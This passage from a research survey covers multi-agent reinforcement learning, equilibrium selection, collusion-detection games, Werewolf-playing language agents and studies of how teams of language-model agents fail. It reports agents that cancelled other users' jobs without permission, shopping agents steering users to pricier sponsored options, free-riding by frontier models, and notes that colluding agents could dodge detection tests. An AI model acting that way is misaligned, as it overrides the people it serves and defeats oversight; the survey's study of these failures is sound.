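A curriculum can also increase the number of agents. In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained several small groups in parallel, combined them into groups twice as large, trained these further and kept the ones that adapted best. In a game of sheep and wolves, they went from 5 agents to 40, with 24 sheep and 16 wolves. At that size, their sheep earned more than ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. Their agents also did better than the alternatives when they doubled the population again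 by copying agents. These results measure reward, not distance from an equilibrium. For very large populations, Niao He's *Learning and Steering Strategic Agents at Scale* discusses replacing individual agents with a model of the population as a whole.

### Finding the better equilibrium

All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the agents find. In general-sum games, it can matter a great deal. The *stag hunt* is a standard example:

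| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 10 for hunting stag and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 for hunting hare. Hunting stag is therefore better only if *p* is above 11/12.

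A policy gradient learner follows the difference between these payoffs, 12*p* − 11. If both hunters start below 11/12, both shift toward hare, which gives each even less reason to hunt stag. When starting probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both hunters start below 11/12 in (11/12)² of cases, so they reach the stag equilibrium in at most 23/144, or 16%, of cases. If a lone stag hunter lost 100 instead of 10, the limit would be about 2%. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this limit.

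Their solution is to train on altered rewards:

1. Draw several random sets of payoffs.
2. Train a pair of agents on each set by policy gradient.
3. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best.
4. If necessary, train that pair further on the original payoffs.

Suppose one altered game pays a lone stag hunter 2 instead of −10. Hunting stag is then better whatever the partner does, so both agents learn it easily. When the original payoffs return, each agent already has a partner who hunts stag, so neither has a reason to stop. Tang and colleagues proved that with *N* altered games, whose payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, this procedure finds the stag equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. Ten altered games raise that probability above 99%, however much a lone hunter stands to lose.

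The theorem covers only this small game, but the method also worked in larger ones. In a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, two players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. They can hunt more efficiently together, but the larger player can eat the smaller one. When losing mass carried no penalty, agents trained with altered rewards reached an average score of 8.9. The same number of ordinary policy gradient learners run in parallel reached 3.3, and agents given a bonus for exploring new situations reached 3.2. Neither method led to cooperation. Part of the higher score came from the players taking turns to let each other eat some of their mass, which raised the score because only eating counted toward it.

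The authors also trained an agent against a mixture of the strategies they had found. When its opponent switched from competing to cooperating halfway through a game, this agent scored 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for an agent trained only to cooperate and 1.1 for one trained only to compete.

The designer still has to decide which rewards to vary and how to rank the results. Ranking is easy in the stag hunt because both players prefer the same equilibrium, but in Chicken each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields. The two agents also train together, so one that has learned to hunt stag may lose 10 when paired with an agent it did not train with.

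### Do simpler methods work as well?

The DeDOL and SACL papers both compared their algorithms with PSRO. Rudolph and colleagues, who include Farina and Kolter, asked whether PSRO and other specialised methods were any better than well-tuned policy gradient methods in self-play. Policy gradient programs usually include a bonus for randomness (*entropy*) and a limit on the size of each update. Both can reduce cycling. One such method, *magnetic mirror descent*, chooses the next strategy π to maximise

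E[*q*(*A*)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ),

where *q*(*A*) is the estimated value of action *A*, ρ is a reference strategy such as uniform play, πₜ is the current strategy and KL measures how much two strategies differ. In rock-paper-scissors with uniform play as the reference, the second term pulls both players toward equal probabilities, and the third keeps them from jumping to a new best response.

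The researchers wrote fast programs to compute exact exploitability in five two-player zero-sum games: a version of Liar's Dice and four board games with hidden moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information states, while many earlier papers had relied on a small poker game with 936 such states. In 7,000 training runs, PSRO and three other specialised methods did not outperform three general policy gradient methods. PSRO was largely uncompetitive, although some of its runs found an equilibrium in one game.

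Tuning may explain why earlier studies found policy gradient methods weak. The best entropy settings were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues do not consider the matter settled, because four of their games are similar, they tested only one version of each type of specialised method, and every run stopped at 10 million steps.

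Their results make DeDOL's large lead over plain PSRO less impressive, since Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with well-tuned self-play. They reflect better on SACL because its method of choosing starting states can be added to a policy gradient method. More entropy wouldn't solve the stag hunt, however, because it pushes each hunter toward hunting stag half the time, and hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with probability above 11/12.

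Good test results also don't prove that policy gradient methods converge. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first such proof for two-player zero-sum sequential games with hidden information. It guarantees that the best strategy found during training approaches an equilibrium of a slightly altered game, but not that the final strategy does. The proof applies only to their method.

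### Algorithms designed by language models

Language models can now help design the learning algorithms. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, modified the code of CFR and PSRO to reduce exploitability in four small games. The researchers then tested the resulting algorithms on those four games and 14 others.

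The new version of CFR had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games, compared with algorithms designed by people. Some of its complexity only helped in the games used to design it. Removing a rule that tracked how much regrets fluctuated made exploitability about seven times as high in those four games, but only about 7% higher in the others. The researchers therefore simplified the algorithm by hand, keeping three features:

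- It discards between half and two-thirds of any negative regret in each round, so an action that did badly early on can quickly return.
- It anticipates the next round by giving the latest regrets extra weight.
- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy.

The simpler version typically had about 24% lower exploitability than the original discovery in the 14 other games. Leaving out the early rounds mattered most, but every test lasted 1,000 rounds, so the cutoff of 500 may suit that length in particular. The redesigned PSRO and its simplified version each had the lowest exploitability in 12 games.

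Li and colleagues don't prove that the new algorithms converge, and they report only one run of the search. Their games have fewer than 350,000 information states, far fewer than the games in the policy gradient study. They also gave PSRO exact best responses, so the tests don't show how well it would work with the approximate ones that reinforcement learning provides.

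## Cooperation and competition among AI agents

All the training methods described above need a reward to train agents. A coordinator who doesn't know what the participants want has no such reward, but may have records of an experienced coordinator at work. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) studied what it takes to copy that expert well. Gokul Swamy proposed the project and came up with its algorithms, Jingwu Tang proved the main results, and Fang and Zhiwei Steven Wu advised.

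### Copying a coordinator

The paper's running example is a route-planning app that learns from an earlier version of itself. Call the earlier version *E*, for expert, and the new one *C*, for copy. If *J*ᵢ is driver *i*'s expected payoff when everyone follows the app, the *value gap* is

max over *i* of [*J*ᵢ(*E*) − *J*ᵢ(*C*)].

When this is zero and every driver follows the app's advice, no driver is worse off than before. But drivers can ignore the app. The *regret gap* is *R*(*C*) − *R*(*E*), where *R* is the largest regret of any driver under the app's advice.

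Suppose the expert sends drivers along a main road, which takes 30 minutes. A side road would take 20 minutes if it stayed clear, but whenever a driver turns onto it, the expert sends other cars that way too and the trip takes 35. Nobody gains by turning off, so the records contain only trips on the main road. A copy trained on them can match the expert perfectly on the main road without learning how to respond when someone leaves it. If the copy keeps the side road clear, a driver who ignores its directions saves 10 minutes, so the regret gap is 10 minutes even though the value gap is zero.

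More records of the same kind would not help, because Tang and colleagues proved that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the game even if the copy behaves exactly like the expert in every situation the expert reaches. If the expert's advice is a correlated equilibrium and the regret gap is zero, the copy's advice is also a correlated equilibrium.

To close the regret gap, the copy has to learn what the expert would recommend after someone disobeys. The paper gives two algorithms for this:

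- MALICE assumes that the expert visits every possible situation with at least some probability β. It gives extra weight to records of situations that would come up more often if an agent deviated, and trains the copy for the worst deviation.
- BLADES assumes that the expert can answer questions. It simulates deviations, asks what the expert would recommend in the situations they lead to, and adds the answers to the training data.

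Both also assume that one wrong move can change an agent's total payoff by at most *u* if the expert gives the advice from then on. With a training error of ε and a game of *H* steps, both algorithms keep the regret gap below a constant times ε*uH*. Under the same assumptions as MALICE, ordinary imitation guarantees only ε*uH*/β, which is 10,000 times as large if the rarest situation has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

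The paper contains no experiments and leaves practical versions of the algorithms to future work. As written, both algorithms go through every deviation available to every agent, which is impossible in a large game unless someone first narrows the list. MALICE's coverage assumption is also awkward, because a coordinator whose advice people follow will rarely see what happens when they don't.

### Finding secret coalitions

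Regret measures how much one agent could gain by deviating alone, but agents can also deviate together. Groups of ride-hailing drivers, for example, have logged off at the same moment to trigger a price surge. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2023) showed how a platform could identify which agents are cooperating by having them play specially designed games.

The basic test for collusion is a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. The platform proposes that both defect. Independent agents have no reason to deviate, but two agents who secretly pool their payoffs can raise their total from 2 to 6 by cooperating, which reveals their collusion.

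Testing every pair among 1,000 agents would take 499,500 games. The algorithm instead adds the payoffs of many pair tests to make one large game, and observes only whether any agent deviates. If one does, the algorithm splits the group of possible partners in half and tests again until it finds the partner. For *n* agents this takes at most *n* log₂ *n* + 3*n* games, or about 13,000 for 1,000 agents.

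In the sequel, *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024), the platform can see which agents want to deviate. It can then search for every agent's partner at the same time and needs only log₂ *n* + 2 rounds, about 12 for 1,000 agents. Xu, Feng and Fang proved that no method can do much better. A platform that can only run auctions needs more rounds, about 45 for 1,000 agents if the largest coalition has three members.

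Both papers assume that a coalition takes every chance to raise its joint payoff. A coalition that recognised the test could pass up a small gain to avoid detection.

### Language models that play Werewolf

A more basic problem with early language models was that they could describe a good strategy without following it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, asked GPT-4 to work out the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. In all 100 games it correctly concluded that it should choose at random, but it picked rock far too often.

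The authors, who include Fang, then built an agent for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Two of the seven players are Werewolves, who kill someone each night. The other side has three ordinary Villagers, a Seer who can check one player each night and a Doctor who can protect one. During the day, everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate. The agent chooses what to say or do in three steps:

1. A language model sorts what it has seen into facts, likely truths and likely lies. It guesses each player's role and rates their reliability from 1 to 10.
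2. The model proposes several actions that follow different strategies. For speeches, it writes one proposal at a time and tries to make each different from the earlier ones.
3. A small neural network chooses among the proposals. The authors trained it by reinforcement learning, with and against its own past versions and language-model agents with fixed styles of play.

Without the last two steps, the agent had clear biases. A Werewolf should choose its first victim at random so the Doctor can't predict it, but the untrained agent favoured player 0. As the Doctor, it protected someone else on the first night 38% of the time, although protecting itself was better. When two players claimed to be the Seer, it usually abstained from voting, even though one of them had to be lying. The trained agent chose victims almost uniformly and, as the Doctor, protected itself 94% of the time.

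Having the language model choose among its own proposals barely helped. Playing as Villagers against the full agent, that version won 23% of games, compared with 22% for a version that made only one proposal and 30% for the version with the trained network. As Werewolves, the three versions won 61%, 61% and 70%, respectively.

The full agent also beat four other language-model agents in a tournament, with the highest win rate in both roles. In a later experiment with 160 recruited people, the trained agent won 52% of its games at a table with six human players, the same as a human in that seat, while the untrained agent won 42%. These figures are uncertain by several percentage points. They measure success against people who had little time to study the agent, so they don't establish its exploitability.

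Later work included another Werewolf study, *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), and training on other games. In *MARSHAL* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained the language model itself instead of a separate network. Fang is not an author, but Zelai Xu, Chao Yu and Yu Wang worked on both this paper and the 2023 Werewolf study. *MARSHAL* trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny poker game and a simplified version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It judges a move by adding up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game and comparing the total with the average for the same role, so a player who moves second isn't rated lower just because that position is harder.

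The trained model improved by up to 28.7% on harder games it had not practised. Its skills also carried over to groups of agents that debated or worked together on maths and science questions, where the average gain was 3.5%. The largest gain was 10 percentage points on AIME, a maths contest, which is only three more correct answers out of 30.

The best models of 2026 can play small games well without this kind of training. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new betting games so that models could not have memorised the solutions. In the 27 games that the researchers solved exactly, frontier models roughly matched equilibrium play, while weaker models lost to it. These are all two-player zero-sum games, so they don't test whether the models can cooperate.

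### Fang on strategic AI agents

In the abstract of an October 2025 talk at Notre Dame, *Strategic Reasoning with and for Large Language Models*, Fang (2025) describes building persuasive, aligned and strategically competent agents for marketing, debate and games. Fang also notes a need for "auditing mechanisms that promote transparency, accountability, and alignment with human values" as AI agents take on more strategic roles. The coalition tests could serve as one such mechanism.

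Fang co-authored Roth, Reig and colleagues' *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, in which people played a Stackelberg security game against a humanoid robot that commented on their play. In a November 2019 press release about the study, *Trash talk hurts, even when it comes from a robot*, she said that we can expect home assistants to be cooperative, but that in online shopping "they may not have the same goals as we do". Newer evidence supports this concern. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 language models on booking flights, and 15 of them favoured a more expensive sponsored option in over half of cases.

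Neither statement mentions catastrophic risk from AI, and the abstract of another of Fang's talks, *Tackling Societal Challenges with Multi-Agent Systems*, which covers poaching, food rescue and mental health, doesn't mention it either. These omissions are not evidence of her view on that risk either way.

### How groups of language-model agents fail

Agents can do badly together even when they share a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but meeting both targets was impossible. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share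 of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a team that does well on one task may still do badly on another.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely to test the whole, notice harmful results or try to fix them. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write a safety specification and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file.

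*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one environment, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team that could not exchange messages achieved 7%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5 never did.

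The study had four environments, and no single remedy worked in all of them:

| Shared resource | A main problem | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Agents did not act, or did not put valuable jobs first | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code | Agents rarely merged the most valuable changes first | Telling agents the priority order |
| Clinic calendar | Agents offered urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit | Stricter booking instructions |
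| Group order or booking | Agents checked out before reading messages | Blocking checkout until they had read them |

In the group-order environment, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 47% succeeded with a lead and 46% succeeded when nothing was changed. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

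Teams can also fail to use knowledge they have. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, agents tended to average expert and non-expert views, and this tendency increased as teams grew. Averaging hurt performance but made the teams harder for a hostile agent to mislead.

### Would equilibrium methods help?

Some of these failures resemble the problems that a mediator solves. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could send requests to A, which could finish six jobs, or B, which could finish two. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, they acted alike. In 17 of 24 groups, every agent chose A and the group finished six jobs. In the other seven, at most two agents chose A and the group finished two to four jobs. When the agents in each group saw different numbers, nine groups finished all eight jobs, even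 though the overall share of requests to A hardly changed. A mediator could reliably get all eight jobs finished by privately sending six or seven agents to A and the rest to B, much as it gives the two drivers in Chicken different instructions.

The computing budget also suits a mediator. Even a lead that could only give advice improved the teams' results at every size. But a user whose jobs always come last might tell their agent to ignore the lead, and the scores don't show how much that user would gain, because they measure value rather than regret. This weakness can go unnoticed while agents follow the lead, just as the flaw in a copied route app can go unnoticed while drivers follow its directions.

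Equilibrium calculations would help the sepsis team less. Its agents shared goals, so once they agreed on how to balance safety and cost, the best joint plan would already be an equilibrium. As in the stag hunt, the difficulty is reaching the better outcome, and appointing a safety lead helped without any calculation. In the group orders, the problem arose earlier, because a recommendation can't work if the agent acts before reading it.

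A broader objection is that equilibrium theory assumes agents maximise known payoffs, and language-model agents don't. The clinic tests support this. When patients' information arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book urgent patients in time. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Across all the clinic scenarios, better instructions raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, although nobody's payoffs had changed. It would also be hard to put a number on every outcome that matters to a patient.

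The best reply is that regret is useful even if today's agents don't maximise anything, because a low-regret plan should hold up if a user switches to a more capable or more selfish agent. This robustness may matter more as models improve. According to the abstract of Zhijing Jin's talk *Multi-Agent Generative AI*, stronger reasoning often makes models more prone to free-riding, and frontier models chose the socially beneficial action in only 62% of cases across thousands of high-stakes scenarios. Mediation, enforceable contracts and reputation systems improved collective welfare, and their effect grew under stronger optimisation pressure.

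There are also ways to work around unknown payoffs. MALICE and BLADES learn from an expert's recommendations, and the coalition tests infer hidden cooperation from how agents respond to payoffs that the platform sets. But these methods make demanding assumptions, and the coalition tests need agents that respond to incentives. The reply is therefore most convincing for capable agents with different owners, such as those competing for a budget. A low-regret plan does little about an agent that never acts or doesn't read its messages, because that agent follows neither the advice nor its own interest.
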